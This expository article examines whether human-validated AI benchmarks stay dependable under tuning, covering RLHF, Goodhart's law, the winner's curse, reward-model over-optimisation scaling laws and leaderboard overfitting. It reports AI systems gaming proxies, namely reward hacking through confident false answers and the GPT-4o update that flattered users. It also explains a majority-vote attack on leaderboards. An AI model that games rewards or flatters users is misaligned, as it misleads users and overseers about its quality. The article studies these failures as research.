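# Whether human-validated benchmarks stay dependable when AI systems are tuned to their validators

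## How human verdicts become benchmarks and then targets

An AI benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which researchers share to compare systems. People write the questions, decide which answers count as correct, or pick the better of two replies. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It points out that people always help create a benchmark's "ground truth", even when the test then runs without them.

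A human-validated benchmark is a test whose items, answer key, rubric or scores rest on human judgements. The people who make these judgements are validators, and each judgement is a verdict, which can be a label, a rating, a vote between two answers, or a pass or fail. Companies quote benchmark scores in their marketing, and under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Developers also use the scores, and the verdicts behind them, to decide what to build next. But a system that developers have adjusted to win validators' approval may win more of it without becoming more correct or useful. Researchers disagree about how often that happens and how badly it damages the benchmarks.

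### The path of one verdict

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is a simple example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected human verdicts for it. A contractor read a prompt, often one typed by a customer, and ranked several answers written by a language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and kept their rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. The company could go on using these stored verdicts after the contractors had left.

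OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer the contractors would prefer. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody labelled the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used at this stage, so the language model was trained on predictions of the contractors' preferences for questions they had never seen.

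OpenAI then returned to human judges, asking its contractors to compare the new system, InstructGPT, with the older GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred InstructGPT even when it had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A separate group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, preferred it at about the same rate. Judgements like theirs, which had no role in building, choosing or training the system under test, are fresh verdicts, and here they confirmed the gain. Ouyang and colleagues still call the experiment with this separate group preliminary, and add that their method fits a system to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

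Developers rarely stop after one round of training. A reward model learns from answers that an early version of the system wrote, and those answers tend to score low. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that once training pushes the scores up, the reward model's predictions drift away from what people prefer, so developers collect verdicts on the new answers and train again. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this about once a week, using verdicts from crowdworkers who talked with the latest assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls RLHF an ongoing process in production systems. The fastest version of this loop may be the one described in *Real-time RL for Composer* by Cursor, a code editor company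 that trains its coding model on real users' sessions and releases a new version every five hours.

Developers can also use verdicts without training on them, through best-of-n selection, in which they produce n candidates and keep the one that scores highest. The candidates can be answers. Bai and colleagues gathered part of their data by having the assistant draft several replies and showing people only those that an early reward model rated best. The candidates can also be whole models, as when a company builds several versions and releases the top scorer. Such selection can tune a system to a benchmark the developer has never trained on, and it leaves no trace in the training data.

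### What a verdict measures, and how it goes wrong

Verdicts are meant to track an underlying quality, Q, such as whether an answer is correct or a summary is useful. A verdict is a proxy for Q, meaning a measure that is easier to obtain and is used in its place, and the two can differ. For example, *CodeReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark that scores automated code reviewers by whether software developers act on their suggestions. A developer may value a suggestion but not act on it, and the benchmark then scores it the same as a wrong one. The benchmark also misses cases where the developer acts on the suggestion in a later change. A reward model is one step further from Q because it predicts verdicts.

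A simple way to write down the error in one validator's verdict V on an answer is

V = Q + B + E

where E is chance error and B is shared bias. Chance error would come out differently if the same person judged the answer again, or if somebody else did. Shared bias is the part that most validators get wrong in the same direction. Averaging over k validators, with independent chance errors of typical size σ, cuts the chance part to σ/√k and leaves B where it was. Suppose people rate answers out of ten, with σ = 2 and a shared bias of 1 in favour of long answers. A hundred validators bring the chance error down to 0.2. The bias is still 1.

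Chance error can be very large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Some of that spread may come from real differences in taste, but the paper suggests that many raters have no real preference about routine factual answers and stock greetings, so their ratings of these mean little.

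Shared bias is harder to notice, because the validators agree with one another. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Results looked good on the company's standing test sets, which it treats as a proxy for usefulness, and in a small user trial whose measures again included thumbs. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment blamed a combination of changes, so the thumbs data alone may not have been enough to cause the flattery. Still, the user trial was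 poorly suited to detecting it, because the trial relied on much the same judgement from the same kind of people as the reward signal.

### Four ways of keeping a verdict

Many human verdicts take the form of answer keys and vetted test items. People decide in advance what counts as correct, or check that each question is fair, and a program then does the scoring. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes as the human-validated subset of a collection of 2,294 real programming problems.

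Votes and ratings record a validator's reaction to a particular answer. On Chatbot Arena, for example, anyone can submit a prompt and choose between replies from two anonymous models. With rubrics, validators set out what a good answer should contain before they see the answer. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench applies 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians, to 5,000 health conversations. A language model often then checks answers against the criteria.

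The remaining form is a model that imitates the validators, such as InstructGPT's reward model. A similar case is the automated judge, a language model that gives verdicts in place of people. Researchers usually accept such a judge because it agrees with stored human verdicts. *TraceDance* (2026) gives an example of this argument. Its panel of judges matched people's pass-or-fail verdicts 81.0% of the time on 84 test cases, but a judge that failed every answer would have matched them 83.3% of the time, because the people failed five answers in six. On a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from luck, the panel scored 0.40 against the people, and the two people scored 0.31 against each other. Both scores are fairly low, and the panel agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other.

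Answer keys dominate published benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching against a correct answer for at least part of the score. Automated judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. (Some keys come from calculation and involve no validator, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside those conferences.)

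The way annotators give their verdicts affects the result. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators assessed legal work that the researchers had produced at known levels of quality. Comparing two documents recovered the known differences better than scoring against expert-written rubrics. It was also quicker, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for rubric scoring.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. A central bank might notice, for example, that the money supply moves in step with spending. If it then adjusts the money supply to control spending, banks and borrowers change their habits and the old relation breaks. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in *‘Improving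 ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She also remarked that the more people come to expect a certain exam performance, the less well exams distinguish between individuals.

With AI systems, the fear is over-optimisation, in which developers tune a system to a proxy so heavily that the proxy score keeps rising while the underlying quality stalls or falls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard example of a model that learns to write long, confident but false answers because the reward model scores them highly.

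Goodhart's law is only a saying, though, and doesn't specify how fast a measure decays or how much tuning is safe. At least one major machine learning benchmark held up better than the law would suggest. Image-recognition systems competed fiercely on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for most of the 2010s, and for nearly a decade the benchmark kept identifying real improvements. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on this history from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says of benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did," though it grants the critics nearly every point, including that benchmarks are gamed.

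How easily a target can be gamed also depends on what determines the score. To inflate its score on *CodeReviewBench*, a company would have to change how thousands of independent developers respond to suggestions. The paper describes this resistance to gaming as a design goal and does not guarantee it.

### Three meanings of "dependable"

Whether a benchmark works depends on what it is used for. Some users may want the score itself to be accurate, so that a system scoring 80% gets about 80% of such tasks right. A buyer choosing between two systems needs only a correct ranking. A developer mostly needs a rise in the score to mean that the system has improved.

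A benchmark can rank systems correctly even when their scores, or the changes in those scores, are misleading. Suppose system A deserves 60 points and system B 55, but lenient validators give them 70 and 65. Both scores are too high, but the ranking is right. A's developers then train it to sound more confident, and its score rises to 74 although it still deserves 60. A still ranks ahead of B, as it should, but it has not improved. If B's developers had used this trick instead and gained six points, B would have scored 71 and wrongly ranked ahead of A.

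ImageNet shows a similar split in real data. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score and that each conclusion needs its own evidence, and they review the evidence for ImageNet. When researchers rebuilt the test set in 2019 using the original procedure, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the images. Years of tuning should, if anything, have made the drop larger for newer and more accurate models, but it was smaller. Gains held up less well than rankings, as the differences between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per picture.

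*K-Bench*, which comes from a company that sells a scientific research assistant, finds the same pattern among automated judges. Three judges scored nine models on 178 real requests from scientists, on a scale where 8 means work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. The judges broadly agreed on the order of the models, but they disagreed on which model came first and on how many reached 8 (none, one or two). *K-Bench* also has no human baseline, so the broad agreement on order could come from a bias the judges share.

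The stability of ImageNet's rankings may not carry over to language models. According to the Max Planck essay, many current benchmarks combine a large number of different tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

A gain is also a ranking, since it places the new version of a system above the old one. It is more fragile than other rankings because developers often keep a new version because it scored well. Two systems from rival laboratories may have had similar amounts of tuning, and then the inflation in their scores roughly cancels when they are compared, but it does not cancel when a system is compared with its own tuned successor.

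### Wrong keys and leaked questions

People often confuse tuning with two other problems that produce misleading scores. In the first, some verdicts were wrong from the start. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets and had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and in the ImageNet validation set about 6% were. These errors distort scores even for systems that nobody has tuned. Correcting them did not change the relative rankings of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection.

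The other is leakage, or data contamination, in which test items end up in a system's training data and the system can recall the answers. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 check of GPT-4 on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. Memorization explains such a result, which does not depend on any validator's preferences.

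Developers can tune a model to a benchmark even when the answer key is correct and no questions have leaked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that this can happen "even without direct contamination", when developers repeatedly run the benchmark and adjust settings in response. Sources use the term "contamination" differently. Bean and colleagues describe how a field gradually selects the methods that suit a popular benchmark, and they regard this as contamination in effect, even if no test item has entered the training data.

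These problems need different remedies. Correcting the answer key fixes initial errors, and writing new questions replaces leaked ones. New questions also expose a system that has adapted only to the quirks of one stored set, including the chance errors in its verdicts. They help much less with a system that has learned a bias its validators share. If validators tend to prefer long or flattering answers, they will prefer them on the new questions too, and so will the next group recruited in the same way.

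## How selecting by verdict magnifies the validators' errors

A few wrong verdicts do little harm if people only average them. They do much more harm when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer or model. A high score can come from high quality or from a large error in the candidate's favour, and the winner's score usually reflects both.

Economists know this problem from auctions as the "winner's curse". When several companies bid for a drilling site of uncertain value, the one that most overestimates that value tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives some figures. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit.

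A person choosing alone has the same problem. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, repeated in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

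### The best of a hundred candidates

A verdict is the sum of quality, shared bias and chance error (V = Q + B + E). The bias affects which answer is selected only if it varies between answers, as it does when validators overrate long ones. If validators raise every score by the same amount, the ranking does not change, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that selecting on such scores cannot cause a systematic decline in quality.

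Suppose that quality (Q), shared bias (B) and chance error (E) are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Quality has a variance of 1, and shared bias and chance error each have a variance of 0.5. The verdict then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414. A developer produces 100 candidates, has validators judge each one and keeps the one that scores highest.

The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.508 standard deviations above the mean. The verdicts have a standard deviation of 1.414, so the winner's verdict averages 2.508 × 1.414, or about 3.55. When the parts of a verdict are normal and independent, each contributes to a high verdict in proportion to its variance. Quality accounts for half of the variance, so it contributes half of the winner's verdict, about 1.77. Shared bias and chance error contribute about 0.89 each.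 The validators rated the winner at twice its true quality, although their verdicts on all 100 candidates were right on average.

Now the developer asks a new panel, recruited in the same way, to judge the winner again. The new panel's chance errors average zero, so the 0.89 that came from the old panel's chance errors disappears. But the new panel shares the old one's bias, so the other 0.89 stays. The winner now scores about 2.66, so half of the overstatement remains.

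The remaining error can be enough to put systems in the wrong order. Suppose a rival enters a single system, not picked from a larger batch, with a true quality of 2.2 and no features that validators overrate or underrate. The new panel scores it at about 2.2 and ranks it below the selected system, even though the selected system's true quality is only 1.77.

How much a new panel helps depends on how much of the error is bias and how much is chance. The table holds the total error variance at 1 and varies only this split. In every row, the top scorer among 100 candidates gets 3.55 from the first panel, but its true score is 1.77.

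| Variance of shared bias | Variance of chance error | New panel's score for the winner | Share of overstatement removed | Correlation between two panels' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.77 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.95 | 90% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.66 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.37 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.55 | 0% | 1.00 |

For a given amount of total error, new validators help most when panels disagree a lot, because a new panel that agrees almost perfectly with the old one mostly repeats its mistakes. Researchers often cite high agreement as evidence that verdicts are good, but by itself it shows only that chance error is small.

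Hiring more validators at the start improves the choice of candidate. If ten people judge each candidate instead of one, the variance of chance error drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and the winner's true quality rises from 1.77 to about 2.01. The validators still overstate that quality by about 1.11, and a new panel of any size would remove only 0.10 of that overstatement.

Real selection follows this arithmetic fairly well when the error comes from chance. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions. The tasks had fixed answer keys, so the chance error came from which questions were in the set. The researchers then measured the true gain on 600 other questions. For the first rewrite that a system accepted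 in its opening round, a formula like the one above predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 percentage points with 16 test questions, and the measured overstatement was 9.1. With 64 questions, the formula predicted 3.8 points and the measured figure was 3.2. With 256, it predicted 1.3 and the measured figure was 0.1. The formula was less accurate on individual tasks, where it was sometimes off by several points.

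Some limits on the overstatement hold even if the errors aren't normally distributed. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) proved a limit on how far the best of M unbiased scores can overstate the winner's true score. If the errors are independent, the limit is √((M − 1)/2M) times the square root of the sum of all the candidates' error variances. They also examined 448 cases of people choosing among language models or classifiers. When each candidate had its own test items, the overstatement typically reached three-quarters of the limit. For the same total number of items, it was markedly smaller when all candidates faced the same items. One likely reason is that an unusually easy set of items then raises every candidate's score.

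All of these results concern chance error, which researchers can estimate by collecting more verdicts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies bias shared by a panel of judges and shows that the judges' disagreements carry no information about it. Estimating this bias requires an outside measure of quality, but any errors in that measure are indistinguishable from a bias that all the judges share. The paper proposes using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. For approved computer code, these might be a later security audit and a count of crashes in use. Researchers calculate the judges' errors against each measure and take the covariance of the two sets of results, which cancels the measures' own errors.

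### Four ways for a measure to fail

In the worked example, heavier selection never does harm. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner's verdict rises to about 5.45 and its true quality to 2.72. The verdict overstates quality by more than before, but the developer still gets a better answer. Many real measures hold up less well under selection. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four kinds, which often occur together.

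The worked example is a case of *regressional* Goodhart. The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting on the measure also selects on the noise. For example, the top-rated summary in a batch may have gone to a lenient rater. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because a person who knows the variances can correct for it. In the worked example, halving every score gives a fair estimate of the winner's quality, but it cannot find a better winner because the order of the scores stays the same.

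In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads to unusual cases in which the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the measure was a simplification that worked only for ordinary cases. For example, if validators have mostly compared short answers, and the longer ones were more complete, a reward model may learn from their votes to reward length and keep doing so when answers run to ten pages. In other cases the relation itself changes beyond some point. Validators might check mathematical proofs reliably up to a certain difficulty, but judge harder ones by how confident the writing looks. New verdicts on the ten-page answers would correct the reward model, whereas new verdicts on the hard proofs would contain the same mistake as the old ones.

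*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises a measure directly, without improving what it was meant to indicate. Validators may approve of answers with citations because careful writers tend to cite their sources. A developer who trains a system to add citations can then gain the validators' approval without making the system any more careful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in test-taking skills. Students' scores on two tests are then likely to agree less than before, because differences in test-taking skill no longer affect both scores.

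The remaining variant, *adversarial* Goodhart, involves other people with goals of their own. A company that knows who will judge its system can tune it to those people's tastes. Validators can also game the measure. If they earn a bonus for agreeing with the majority, they have a reason to guess what the others will say instead of judging the answer. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to a story, possibly a legend, about colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and some people bred them.

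### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

None of this shows how much tuning a reward model can take before quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more verdicts than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a simulated "gold" judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate it. The researchers then tuned a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models and recorded how the gold judge scored it.

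One test question was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. When a small reward model picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge". When it picked from 100, it chose a nonsensical answer about a tornado. The small model's own score for its choice rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold judge's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, though, and the pattern becomes clear only in averages over many questions. With 30,000 candidates, for example, the small model chose an answer about potholes that the gold judge scored slightly higher than the sponge.

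To put different amounts of tuning on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the tuned system had moved from the original. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / P₀(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability that the tuned system writes answer x, P₀(x) is the probability that the original writes it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero if the two systems behave identically, and it grows as the tuned system more often writes answers that the original would rarely have written. For best-of-n selection it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for 100 candidates and 10 for 60,000. The researchers took the distance d to be the square root of KL, so the distances in these two cases are about 1.9 and 3.2.

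For best-of-n selection, the average gold reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial benefit of moving away from the original system and β is the rate at which that benefit wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. To take made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25 put the peak at d = 2, or about 150 candidates.

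For reinforcement learning, the formula was

R = d(α − β ln d)

which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of βe^(α/β − 1). The gain disappears only at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Reinforcement learning also covers much more distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the two formulas can't show which method is safer at a given d.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different curves to see which fit their data. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

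Larger reward models held up better under tuning. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the reward model's size, but β fell smoothly as the model grew, so the peak was higher and further out. More data also helped, although the researchers found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve them. The size of the language model being tuned made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from tuning than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, probably because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same distance.

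In the worked example with 100 candidates, true quality always rises with the verdict, and Gao and colleagues prove the same relation for normally distributed noise. Their gold scores eventually fell, so regressional Goodhart cannot be the only cause. They attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because tuning had produced answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they thought the systems of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that the formulas might fail for more capable systems.

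The gold judge was a model, and no person scored the tuned answers, so the curves are limited evidence about human-validated benchmarks. The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the judge it was trained to imitate, which corresponds to the gap between a reward model and its validators. It doesn't measure the gap between validators and underlying quality, because it treats the gold judge's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If real validators share a bias, their approval could keep rising after quality has started to fall, and true quality would then peak earlier than these curves suggest.

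### What later work has confirmed and revised

The basic pattern has appeared in many other settings: the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score turns down. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a system on stored preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the pattern in systems trained on written scoring criteria. On one set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, calls the pattern consistent across training methods and model sizes.

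Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under some technical conditions, true quality under best-of-n selection changes direction at most once as n increases. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

Quality can fall from the start if the bias in the worked example is changed. Suppose shared bias has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, because the features validators love most, such as flattery, tend to make answers worse. The covariance between bias and quality is then −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. Adding quality's own variance of 1 gives a covariance between verdict and quality of −0.2. Because this is negative, choosing the candidate with the higher verdict from a pair gives a worse answer, on average, than choosing at random.

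The largest revision concerns how much tuning a stored set of verdicts can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from two facts. A system that stays within a KL divergence of K from the original can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations of quality. And M comparisons contain information about at most 2M answers, the best of which lies only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. The possible gain therefore grows roughly as

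√min(ln M, K)

Once K passes roughly ln M, the stored verdicts have nothing more to offer, and further tuning risks over-optimisation.

Because of the logarithm, gains from extra data come very slowly. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase over which √ln M grows by only about 40%. When the labels had no errors, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. They then drew the labels at random, with the better answer only more likely to win. This reversed about a third of them. The fit was a little looser, and for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm matched the data about equally well. The formula gives the rule for data that Gao and colleagues could not find in 2022. The gold judge was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and the researchers leave a test with human preferences to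 future work.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would stand up to tuning equally well, and they found weak evidence for it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found evidence against this when it compared reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer at once. The reasoning models did better on a fixed test, but the systems trained against them usually did worse according to a gold model. Larger reward models still gave better results, as in Gao and colleagues' 2022 study. So a reward model's agreement with stored verdicts is not enough to show that it can serve as a training target.

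Retraining the reward model on new verdicts during tuning helps, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculated from the 2022 formula that splitting the tuning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would add about 0.69βd, but going from three to four would add only about 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with a simulated gold judge and found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, with improvements levelling off after three rounds.

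### When one extreme error is enough

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Human heights are roughly normally distributed, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth is distributed much less evenly, and one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a town combined. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

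Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the system's KL divergence from the original, hoping that staying close to the original will keep it from drifting into bad behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A system can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its true quality is no better than the original's.

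A system can raise its average reward by exploiting a huge error very rarely. Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/x² chance that an answer's error exceeds x. An error above one million then has a probability of one in a trillion. Altering the system to give such an answer once in 100,000 times adds at least 1,000,000/100,000 = 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence from the original system is only about 0.00015, less than a thousandth of the divergence produced by picking the better of two answers. The other 99,999 answers in 100,000 are the same as before, so the quality of the answers hardly changes.

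If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues find a similar difference when a developer keeps only answers that score above a very high threshold. Those answers are excellent when the errors have light tails, but when the tails are heavy enough, they are on average no better than the rest, because almost all of them passed the threshold through one enormous error.

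The effect of selecting by verdict depends on how heavy the tail of the validators' errors is compared with the tail of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises this line of work and adds a benign case, in which quality has the heavier tail and selection stays useful.

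So far there is little sign of heavy tails in real reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would get extreme, undeserved scores from one of the models. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. These tests are indirect evidence because they measured rewards, not errors. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't.

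A vote or a rating out of ten has a maximum, which limits the error in any single human verdict. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophic case. But many reward models turn verdicts into scores with no fixed limit, which makes that case possible again.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created the problem artificially by raising a reward model's scores to high powers, up to the tenth. This keeps the order of the answers but makes the extreme scores enormous. Under the usual KL penalty, quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. It was much steadier under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which grows faster than KL when a rare answer becomes far more likely. Their theory also suggests that best-of-n selection is less vulnerable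 to such extremes, because a developer who draws only 100 answers is unlikely to come across a one-in-a-trillion error.

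## What happens when one stored set of verdicts is used again and again

Choosing the best of a batch inflates the winner's score once, but developers return to the same stored verdicts many times, and each score they see affects what they try next. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a benchmark score is a good estimate of performance on new items: the items are a random sample from the same source as the new ones, there are enough of them, and the system does not depend on them. Reuse breaks the last condition, even if the developers see only the scores and never the verdicts.

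Such reuse is routine. The official test labels for ImageNet are secret, so researchers usually report results on its public validation pictures, and many also tune on them. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) mention an official example script for PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, that scores the model on these pictures after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, yet more than 15,000 papers have reported results on it, according to a count cited in the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and each may have involved many unreported evaluations.

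### How scores give away the answers

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, each with a stored yes-or-no verdict hidden from outsiders. Anyone can submit a list of 10,000 answers and receive a score. A developer who knows nothing about the subject makes 400 lists by tossing a coin for each answer.

Each list should get about 5,000 answers right, give or take 50. The developer keeps the lists that score above 5,000 by luck and reverses every answer in those that score below, so a list with 4,960 right becomes one with 5,040. The resulting 400 lists are right 50.4% of the time, on average.

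The developer then takes a majority vote on every item. On a typical item, about 201.6 of the 400 lists agree with the stored verdict, where chance would give 200. The number varies from item to item with a standard deviation of about 10, so the average lead is 0.16 standard deviations. As a result, the majority is right on 56.3% of the stored items. On new items it is right 50% of the time, because the lists are random.

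The single luckiest list would have scored only about 51.5%. The majority vote does better because it combines the small chance advantage of every list. Its score rises as the developer adds lists, and would reach 62.5% with 1,600 and about 79% with 10,000. The vote reproduces the stored verdicts whether they are right or wrong, so part of its score comes from matching the validators' mistakes.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) tried a similar attack in a simulation of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. They kept only the random lists that beat chance and took the majority vote. The leaderboard used 4,000 hidden labels, and another 8,000 served as a check. The leaderboard score improved quickly with the number of submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed near chance. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too precise to stop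 the attack. Rounding helps only if it is coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden labels, or about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

Few developers submit random guesses, but ordinary development can have a similar effect. A team might test 400 small changes to its system, keep each one that raised the score and combine them. Some of those changes are real improvements, but others raised the score only by chance on these particular items, so the final system's score includes both kinds of gain.

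### How large the error can become

The size of the error depends on whether the developer chose the systems before seeing any scores. If so, standard probability theory gives a 95% chance that all k scores lie within

√[ln(2k/0.05) / 2n]

of the systems' true performance. For 400 systems and 10,000 items this is 2.2 percentage points, and for a million systems it is still only 3.0. The error grows as √(log k / n), which is so slow that a test set could serve almost indefinitely.

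If each system can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as √(k / n), as the majority vote shows. The vote's score exceeds chance by roughly √(k / n)/π while k is much smaller than n. At this rate, a popular benchmark would soon become unreliable. With 15,000 systems and 10,000 items, √(k / n) is greater than one, so the bound allows any score.

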